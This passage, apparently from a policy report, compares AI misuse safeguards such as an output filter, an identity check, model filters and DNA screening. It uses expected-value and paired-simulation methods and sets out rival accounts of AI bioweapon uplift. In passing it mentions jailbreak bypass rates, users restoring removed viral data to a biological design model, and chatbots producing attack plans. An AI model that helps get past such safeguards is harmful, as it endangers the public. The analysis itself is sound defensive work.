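In the worked example, total harm multiplies both safeguards' effects, just as the number of attackers does. If q is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.9, the filter's cost per unit of effect is 85% of the identity check's, whatever the total harm.

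The total still affects which safeguard has the higher net benefit. A unit is one hundredth of the whole risk, so the earlier switching point of $0.385M per unit means the identity check is the better choice only if the developer values the whole risk at more than $38.5M a year.

Suppose the developer's middle estimate for the whole risk is $25M a year, with a 90% chance that it lies between $2.5M and $250M. At $25M, the filter is the better choice. But if the uncertainty is log-normal, the high values pull the average up to about $67M, and at that figure the identity check is better. Uncertainty about the whole risk therefore affects which safeguard to buy, even though it cancels out of the ranking.

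Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes a similar distinction. An operator who wants to change a nuclear power plant may need only part of the plant's risk model to estimate how much the change affects the chance of core damage. Depending on the size of that effect, the commission may also need an estimate of the plant's total risk before it decides whether to approve the change.

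### When a shared input stops cancelling

An input cancels out of a ranking by cost per unit of effect only if it multiplies both safeguards' effects by the same factor and leaves their costs unchanged. The filter and the identity check face the same attackers, so q is the same for both, but it doesn't cancel because it changes only the filter's effect.

| Input | Effect on the ranking by cost per unit | Exception |
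|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Cancels | One safeguard's cost or capacity depends on the number |
| Harm per event | Cancels | The harm per event is uncertain for one group of attackers only |
| Skilled share | Does not cancel | Both safeguards lose the same proportion of their effect as it rises |
| Bypass rate | Does not cancel | The same trick weakens both safeguards equally |
| Substitution | Does not cancel if the groups differ | The same share of blocked harm moves elsewhere in both groups |

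Capacity limits are easy to overlook. If a review team can handle 500 cases a year and is already full, a tenfold increase in attackers would cut the share it stops to a tenth, while a filter would still stop the same percentage.

Total harm can also stop cancelling if it tends to be high when q is high. This correlation seems plausible because a world with many capable attackers is probably more dangerous. Suppose total harm is 50 units if q is 0.2 and 150 if q is 0.9. The average is still 100 units, so the identity check still removes 60 on average. The filter removes 34 units in the first case and 39 in the second, for an average of 36.5 instead of 47. Its cost per unit rises from $0.21M to $0.27M, so the identity check, at $0.25M, becomes the more cost-effective safeguard.

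The two safeguards tie when the total is twice as high at the higher value of q. An analyst who drops the total from the comparison because they treat it as a separate uncertainty would miss this. Experts can therefore disagree about how dangerous the pathway is, but they need to consider whether it would be more dangerous if skilled attackers dominated.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

In December 2025 the risk research group SaferAI published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, which show how large and uneven the errors in absolute estimates can be. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) covers scenarios from amateur phishing to state espionage. For each, it estimates yearly damage without AI, with the best AI of the time, and with a future AI that could solve every task in two hacking benchmarks.

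Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part in a Delphi study of one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability. Because this was so much work, they had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts and used its answers for the other eight scenarios.

Each run of the simulation draws all the factors from one randomly chosen expert, which preserves the links between that person's answers. Suppose one expert gives each of four factors a value of 1 and another gives each a value of 3. Drawing one expert at a time gives a product of either 1 or 81, with an average of 41. Drawing each factor separately from a random expert gives an average of only 16, mostly from combinations that neither expert believes.

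In the ransomware scenario, human experts expected AI to increase total risk far more than simulated experts did, and the gap could exceed a factor of ten. The two groups' probabilities were within 6% of each other on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, were as much as 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if three quantities were each 70% lower, the total would be about 37 times lower.

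That disagreement would mostly cancel in a comparison of two safeguards against this one scenario, because the number of attackers and the damage per attack multiply both safeguards' effects, but it wouldn't cancel in a comparison across scenarios. Suppose one model puts the harm from novices at 50 units and another puts the harm from skilled attackers at 50, so q is 0.5. If both figures are ten times too low, q is still 0.5, but if only the figure for skilled attackers is ten times too low, the true q is 0.91 and the identity check becomes the cheaper way to remove a unit of risk.

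Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but believe the results can help with "relative and directional analysis", such as deciding which risks to tackle first. Two of their scenarios give some reason to doubt this. For state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the modelled total risk was lower with the AI of the time than without it. The simulated experts suggested that AI tools might hinder attackers, but their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those of the baseline estimates, which lowered the averages. This kind of error affects some scenarios more than others, so it can distort both how the scenarios rank and whether risk appears to rise or fall.

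For each of the four main factors, Murray and colleagues also measured how much the distribution of total risk would shift if that factor were known. All four contributed similarly to the spread in total risk. A developer choosing between safeguards needs to know what drives the spread in the *difference* between them, so this result doesn't show that research on any one factor would achieve little. For example, the number of attackers could account for a quarter of the uncertainty about total risk but none of the uncertainty about which safeguard is cheaper per unit.

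Analysts can't yet answer that question with these models, because the models include no new defences and assume that attackers have full use of the AI. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the risk by the chance that an attacker gets past the AI's safeguards (the bypass rate). To compare a filter with an identity check, an analyst would need a separate bypass rate for each safeguard against each kind of attacker, and these rates don't cancel.

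### Whether to model dependence explicitly

SaferAI's simulation links factors that the same expert estimated, but omits most of the links between the factors themselves. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more people might attempt an attack if it were more likely to succeed, and that they don't measure this effect.

Leaving out a safeguard's effect on the number of attempts can change which safeguard is chosen. Suppose attempts in each group fall in proportion to the chance of success, so that a safeguard that halves the chance of success cuts the harm to a quarter. The filter then removes 96% of the harm from novices and 36% from skilled attackers, and the identity check removes 84% from both. By coincidence, the two safeguards still tie on cost per unit at a q of 2/3. But if q is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.9, the identity check has the higher expected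 net benefit once the whole risk is worth about $24M a year, down from $38.5M.

An analyst can represent such links in two main ways. If two factors have a known common cause, such as the attacker's skill, the analyst can add that cause to the model and make both factors depend on it. If the cause is unknown, the analyst can make the factors rise and fall together with a *copula*, a formula that joins several distributions without changing any of them. Murray and colleagues prefer modeling common causes in principle and decided against copulas for simplicity.

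Leaving out the correlations between factors is easier to defend than it may look. Ten factors have 45 pairs, and an expert who struggles to estimate the number of attackers will probably struggle more to estimate how closely it is correlated with the damage per attack. Bad guesses about 45 correlations could do more harm than leaving them out. But leaving out a correlation means assuming it is zero, which is implausible for profits and the number of criminals. Experts could instead estimate the total directly and allow for the correlations in their heads, but then nobody could check how they had done it, and two experts might be picturing different attacks.

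To rank safeguards, the analyst can leave out most of the 45 links. A link between the number of attackers and the damage per attack changes total harm, but it multiplies both safeguards' effects by the same factor. The links worth modelling are those that involve something specific to one safeguard or that connect total harm with q. There may be only three or four of these, and most have an obvious common cause that security experts could discuss.

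### What catfish farms have in common

Environmental scientists face the same problem when comparing products by *life-cycle assessment*, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. Two products may use electricity from the same power stations, so uncertainty about those stations' emissions makes both totals uncertain but adds little uncertainty about which product is cleaner. In a *paired simulation*, the analyst draws one value for each shared input per run and uses it for both products.

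Henriksson, Heijungs and colleagues (2015), in *Product Carbon Footprints and Their Uncertainties in Comparative Decision Contexts*, compared 36 family-owned catfish farms in Vietnam with 36 corporate ones. The two groups used different mixes of feed but otherwise relied on the same supply chain, so the researchers used the same drawn values for both. They drew pond emissions separately because those depend on the farm. Each group's footprint had a wide range, but when the researchers subtracted one footprint from the other within each of 1,000 runs, the family farms' footprint was higher by a median of 824 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent per tonne of fish.

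Pairing can greatly change how certain a comparison looks. *Why statistical testing and confidence intervals should not be used* (von Brömssen and Röös, 2020) gives a simple example in which one product had higher emissions than the other in 1,675 of 2,000 runs without pairing and 1,975 with it. The spread for each product alone looked almost the same either way.

The effect can be larger for safeguards because total harm is so uncertain. Suppose q is known to be 0.2 and the total has the hundredfold log-normal spread used above. If the analyst draws a separate total for each safeguard, the filter has the lower cost per unit in only about 61% of runs. If the analyst uses the same total for both, the filter has the lower cost per unit in every run. Likewise, the improved filter described earlier removes more risk than the original at every value of q, but an unpaired simulation with even odds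 on q would rank the original higher in the quarter of runs that draw skilled attackers for the improved filter and novices for the original.

von Brömssen and Röös warn that analysts could also pair too much. Pairing inputs that are not really shared makes the difference look far more certain than it is. Henriksson and colleagues point out that the emissions from making aluminium can vary a hundredfold between countries, and that analysts can still compare aluminium products fairly accurately by using a global average for all of them. This works as long as the products buy from the same world market. If one manufacturer always buys from Iceland, the average hides a real difference.

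Researchers also disagree about how to report the results. Henriksson and colleagues applied a significance test to their 1,000 differences. Heijungs (2020), in *On the number of Monte Carlo runs*, showed that many runs can make a false difference look highly convincing, and suggested using no more runs than there are real observations behind the inputs. Heijungs would not simulate when the inputs don't come from samples. That rule would exclude nearly every simulation of AI safeguards, since most of the inputs are expert judgements.

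Von Brömssen and Röös attribute the problem to the test. Extra runs add no information about the world, so a test that treats them as new observations will eventually find any difference significant. Counting the percentage of runs in which one product does better avoids this flaw, because the percentage stabilises as the number of runs increases. This method seems better for safeguards, provided readers remember that the percentage describes the model. *Environmental impact of single-use, reusable, and mixed trocar systems*, which compares instruments for keyhole gallbladder surgery, follows this advice. It uses paired runs and counts a difference as real only if the middle 95% of the simulated differences are all on one side of zero. A developer should not copy that cutoff, because it would bring back the bias towards existing safeguards that Claxton criticised.

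### How to run a paired analysis of safeguards

Before the first run, the analyst should list the inputs and decide which are shared by both safeguards and which take a separate value for each. The number of attackers, the harm per event and q are shared, while the effort needed to jailbreak the filter and the price of a borrowed account are specific to one safeguard. In each run, the analyst picks one expert, draws the shared inputs once and the specific ones separately, and calculates the net benefit of the filter, the identity check and no safeguard.

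Some inputs will be hard to classify. The two bypass rates may rise together, because persistent attackers may be better at both finding jailbreaks and borrowing accounts. Suppose q is 0.5 and uncertainty about bypass is equally likely to raise or lower each safeguard's effect by 15 units. If persistence drives both shifts, so that they always match, the identity check removes more risk in every run. It does so in 75% of runs if the shifts are independent, and in 50% if they always go in opposite directions. The analyst should publish the results for each defensible assumption about how the shifts are related, since choosing only the most favourable one would hide the uncertainty.

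The report should give the average difference in net benefit as well as the share of runs in which each safeguard does better. With even odds on q and the log-normal spread around $25M, the identity check has a higher net benefit than the filter in about 32% of paired runs, but its net benefit is $3.7M a year higher on average. The analyst should also repeat the simulation with total harm tied to q, because that link alone can reverse the ranking by cost per unit.

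## Rival accounts of how misuse leads to harm

A paired simulation varies its inputs but uses the same equations in every run, so wider input ranges won't capture any disagreement among experts about the equations. In biology, many experts disagree about what stops people from making weapons today. On the *knowledge account*, would-be attackers mainly lack know-how, which an AI model could supply. On the *skills account*, they mainly lack practical skills, laboratories and materials, which a chatbot can't give them. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews with more than a dozen biosecurity experts, notes that the field has no consensus about AI's likely impact.

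Suppose 10% of would-be attackers know a workable plan, 10% could carry one out in a laboratory, and a model raises the share who know a plan to 50%. If knowledge and laboratory ability are unrelated, the share who could succeed is the product of the two, so it rises from 1% to 5%. But the people who can do the laboratory work may be the same trained biologists who already knew a plan. In that case, 10% could succeed with or without the model.

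If an analyst multiplies the two shares, varying the share of attackers who can do the laboratory work from 1% to 90% changes the size of the risk, but the model still raises it fivefold. So even a range this wide leaves out the possibility that the model adds nothing to the risk.

### The evidence for each account

Supporters of the knowledge account often cite Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The forum post *AI and Cheap Weapons* points out that the cult had plenty of resources but grew a vaccine strain of anthrax as a weapon and produced contaminated sarin. The post argues that technical help would have made these weapons many orders of magnitude more lethal. That seems right about the anthrax, since someone with better knowledge would have known the strain was harmless. The sarin is more ambiguous, because clumsy work can contaminate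 a batch as easily as ignorance can.

Models also do well on questions that were supposed to require laboratory experience. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 could match a top-performing team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a warning from the think tank CNAS that this kind of troubleshooting could help non-state groups acquire biological agents sooner. According to the forum post *How to solve AI biosecurity*, Anthropic found in 2025 that people using Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well on tasks related to acquiring a bioweapon. Neither Anthropic's test nor the virology test required anyone to make anything.

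Supporters of the skills account emphasise the steps after planning. Peppin and colleagues describe a chain in which an attacker turns an idea into genetic data, turns the data into a live agent, grows and tests it, and disperses it. Information helps mainly at the beginning. Among the early planning experiments they review, a RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100, half of them biology PhDs, found no statistically significant benefit from adding a language model to internet access.

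Those experiments used models that are now badly out of date. They also support the skills account less directly than they appear to. If a model adds nothing to what people can find online, filtering it will achieve little, but that doesn't show that laboratory work is what stops attackers. The later novice trial tested laboratory work and found no clear uplift, but many participants used the wrong DNA, which is partly a failure of knowledge.

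The case that access to materials limits misuse more than access to information is probably clearest for smallpox. Stewart, in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*, notes that the virus's genome is freely available online, while the virus itself exists only at two highly secure sites. In 2017 scientists recreated the related horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Much of the relevant information about such a virus has been public for years, so controls on who can buy DNA may matter more than controls on what a chatbot will explain.

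Either account could stop being true as AI improves. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) raised the possibility that AI laboratory assistants would help turn biological designs into physical agents. If a model could guide a beginner through each step of the lab work, a filter on that model would be valuable even if a lack of hands-on skill had been the main obstacle until then.

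### A ranking that depends on the account

Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check their customers and the sequences they order. This screening happens outside the AI model, but a regulator with limited time and money may have to decide whether to press for it or for model filters first. Suppose each costs $10M a year. The figures below are illustrative, and the model filter is separate from the output filter in the earlier example.

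| | Units removed: knowledge account | Units removed: skills account | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model filter | 60 | 10 | 35 |
| DNA screening | 20 | 50 | 35 |

The filter still removes 10 units under the skills account because some trained people would use the model to fill gaps in their knowledge. Screening removes only 20 units under the knowledge account because a model that can teach someone to make a virus can probably also help them find a supplier that doesn't screen.

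If w is the weight on the knowledge account, the filter removes an average of 10 + 50w units and screening removes 50 − 30w. They tie when w is one half. At a weight of 0.6, the filter removes more (40 units to 32), and at 0.4, screening does (38 to 30). Someone who considers every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 acceptable can't rank them.

*Bayesian model averaging* is the standard way to choose the weights and combine the results. The analyst gives each account a prior probability, updates it on the evidence, and then averages the accounts' predictions:

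weight on an account = prior × chance of the evidence under that account ÷ sum of the same product over all accounts

average units removed = sum over all accounts of weight × units removed under that account

The method calculates the probability of the evidence under an account by averaging over that account's uncertain inputs, so it covers uncertainty about both the inputs and the equations.

Averaging can also identify a good compromise that ranks first under neither account. Suppose that a third measure, perhaps better monitoring of laboratories, also costs $10M and removes 40 units under either account. It ranks below the filter under the knowledge account and below screening under the skills account. With equal weights on the two accounts, it removes 40 units on average, compared with 35 for each of the other measures. A regulator who considered only the best measure under each account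 would miss it.

### Weights without events

The formula works well for weather models, which forecasters can check against thousands of days, but analysts have almost no data for checking accounts of misuse. Suppose the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic is 1.0% under the knowledge account and 0.15% under the skills account, which are Righetti's estimates with and without AI help. An analyst who starts with equal weights and then sees ten years without such an epidemic should lower the weight on the knowledge account only to 48%. A single epidemic in the first year would raise it from 50% to 87%.

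Without events to fit, the weights come mostly from judgement. Even equal weights depend on how the analyst divides up the accounts. Hands-on skill and access to materials are different obstacles, so someone could reasonably count them as two accounts, making three in all, and give each a weight of one third. If the units removed stayed the same, screening would then lead by 40 to 27. An analyst could exploit this by splitting the account they favour. Near copies of a safeguard distort its chance of being best in a similar way.

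Another option is to give more weight to people who have predicted related results well. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the 15 forecasters who were most accurate about the novice trial gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18% before they saw the results, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel. Afterward, they lowered it to 0.10%. This is a reason to suspect the total risk is lower than most people think, but it doesn't show which account those 15 forecasters believe.

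The panel as a whole lowered its forecasts of novices' ability to make a virus much more than its forecasts of outbreaks. Many forecasters evidently think outbreaks depend largely on something else, such as trained attackers or laboratory accidents, which the outbreak question also covered. A trial can therefore change people's minds about novices without much changing the weight they give to each of the two accounts.

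### What the average leaves out

Critics object that averaging hides the disagreement. With equal weights, the filter and screening tie at 35 units, so the choice looks unimportant even though choosing the wrong one loses 40 units under either account. If a unit is worth $0.4M, learning which account is right would be worth $8M a year, nearly as much as either measure costs, but a regulator who saw only the average might spend nothing on finding out.

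Analysts can deal with most of this objection by publishing the whole table. The objection that the true account may be missing is harder to answer. The weights always add up to one, so the method divides all the probability among the listed accounts. If they are all wrong, more evidence will tend to concentrate the weight on the least inaccurate one, and the analyst will become more confident in a wrong account. Carpenter and colleagues say the central limitation of current risk analysis is that it is difficult to list the possible catastrophes, and an analyst who struggles to do that will probably also struggle to list the ways they could happen.

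A possible missing account is that most terrorists don't want biological weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. Suppose that under this account each measure removes only 5 units. If this account gets a weight of 40% and the other two get 30% each, the filter and screening still tie, but at 23 units instead of 35. At $0.4M per unit, the value of each measure falls from $14M to $9.2M, which is less than its $10M cost.

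Reports from the field partly support that account. Lawfare's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, citing former members of Boko Haram, reports that the group began using AI years ago and now uses it in combat and daily operations. The article also describes an investigation by the US Government Accountability Office, published in November 2026, in which four leading chatbots produced viable plans for attacks such as bombings and strikes on the power grid. Both cases involve cheap, accessible AI and fairly conventional violence, so they are a reason to worry about misuse in general but provide little evidence that either biological account is right.

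An analyst could reserve some weight for accounts that nobody has thought of, but would then have to estimate how much risk each measure removes under an unspecified account. The natural guess is that both measures remove the same small amount. The reserved weight then affects whether either measure is worth buying, but the ranking still depends only on the accounts already listed.

### Separate rankings and mixed protection

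Analysts who distrust the weights can report a ranking for each account, along with the weight at which the choice changes, and let readers apply their own weights. But the regulator still has to choose, and may pick the account that suits a decision it has already made.

A regulator can also split the money between the two measures. Suppose that spending half the budget on a measure achieves 70% of its full effect, because the easiest improvements come first, and that the two measures work independently within each account.

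| | Knowledge account | Skills account | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only, $10M | 60 | 10 | 35 |
| Screening only, $10M | 20 | 50 | 35 |
| Half of each, $10M | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| All of both, $20M | 68 | 55 | 61.5 |

The half-and-half mix has the highest average of the three $10M options for any weight between about 26% and 75%. Most people who are unsure between the two accounts would probably choose a weight in that range, so they could agree on the mix without agreeing on the weight. Funding both in full removes 16.5 more units for an extra $10M, or about $0.61M per extra unit, which is too expensive if removing a unit is worth $0.4M.

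The mix depends on half the money buying most of the benefit, which may not be true of screening. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that existing American rules improve screening for federally funded research but don't bind all private suppliers, so attackers can look for one with weak screening. If half the budget bought only 20% of screening's effect, the mix would remove about 30 units on average, fewer than either measure alone. Spending more also has limits. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* treats model safeguards and DNA screening as the two critical choke points but expects screening based on lists of known sequences to miss future AI designs. It also reports that users of Evo, an AI model for designing biological sequences, have put back harmful viral data that its developers had removed.

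### What forecasters expect from both measures

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, and fell to 0.4% if governments and companies then adopted both model safeguards and DNA screening. By these estimates, the two measures together would prevent about 89% of the added risk.

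This forecast supports adopting both measures but doesn't show how to rank them. If they work independently, the 89% reduction in added risk could come, to take two invented splits, from model safeguards that prevent 80% and screening that prevents 47%, or from the reverse. If the measures cost the same, the one that leaves less risk when adopted alone should rank first in this scenario.

Even that ranking would apply only if the scenario came true. The forecasters had to assume that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a virus, so the hands-on barrier no longer stopped them. That comes close to assuming the skills account is wrong. A regulator who thinks the skills account may be right would also need forecasts for a world in which AI models give good advice and most novices still fail.

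The measures were also stronger than anything one developer could put in place alone. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, says the model safeguards included a requirement to keep frontier models proprietary as well as protection against jailbreaks. Together, these would prevent much of the switching to other models that weakens a filter on a single company's model. The screening was a legal requirement across major economies, so it would leave fewer suppliers with weak screening than current American rules do.

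Another reason to be careful with these forecasts is that people may change them once the event they assume has happened. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the Virology Capabilities Test. The median participant did not expect that until after 2030, but o3 had done it by April 2025. Yet when Parry and colleagues later asked a panel of 77 people about a very similar outcome in 2028, the median was still 0.3%. The panels differed, and some respondents may not have known about the test result. But people may also have decided, once a model had matched the top team, that answering questions about experiments was less dangerous than it had sounded. Forecasts of how much a safeguard would help could shift in the same way once somebody installs it.

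### Tests that could separate the accounts

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, Belfer Center, October 2026) studies how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack. Predictions like these can help rank safeguards if supporters of the two accounts would give them different odds.

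The table shows how this would work for three possible findings about a biological plot. The findings and probabilities are invented and do not come from the pre-mortem. The weight on the knowledge account starts at 50%.

| Finding | Chance under knowledge account | Chance under skills account | New weight on knowledge account | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attackers had no laboratory training | 60% | 15% | 80% | Filter |
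| The plan was sound but the laboratory work failed | 20% | 60% | 25% | Screening |
| The attackers used an open-weight model | 50% | 50% | 50% | Tie |

The last finding would matter a great deal for estimating substitution but wouldn't help to choose between the accounts. A cyberattack would probably tell us little about either, since it doesn't involve growing an organism. Investigators could learn more from failed biological plots, which are likely to be more common than successful ones, provided they record the step at which each plot failed. They would also have to allow for the safeguards in place at the time, since a filter that stops most novices could make the skills account look right even if it was wrong.

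Trials could provide evidence before any plot occurs. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core laboratory tasks if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if they repeated it in 2030. A result of 30% would strongly suggest that models had begun to help novices overcome the hands-on barrier.

A better design would vary advice and skill separately. Researchers could give some novices access to AI, some a few weeks of laboratory training, some both and some neither, and set them all the same harmless tasks. If AI helped only the trained novices, practical skill would be the bottleneck, as the skills account implies. If AI multiplied success by about the same factor for trained and untrained novices, it would be reasonable to model success as knowledge multiplied by laboratory ability. If untrained novices with AI did as well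 as trained novices without it, AI would be supplying some of the skill.
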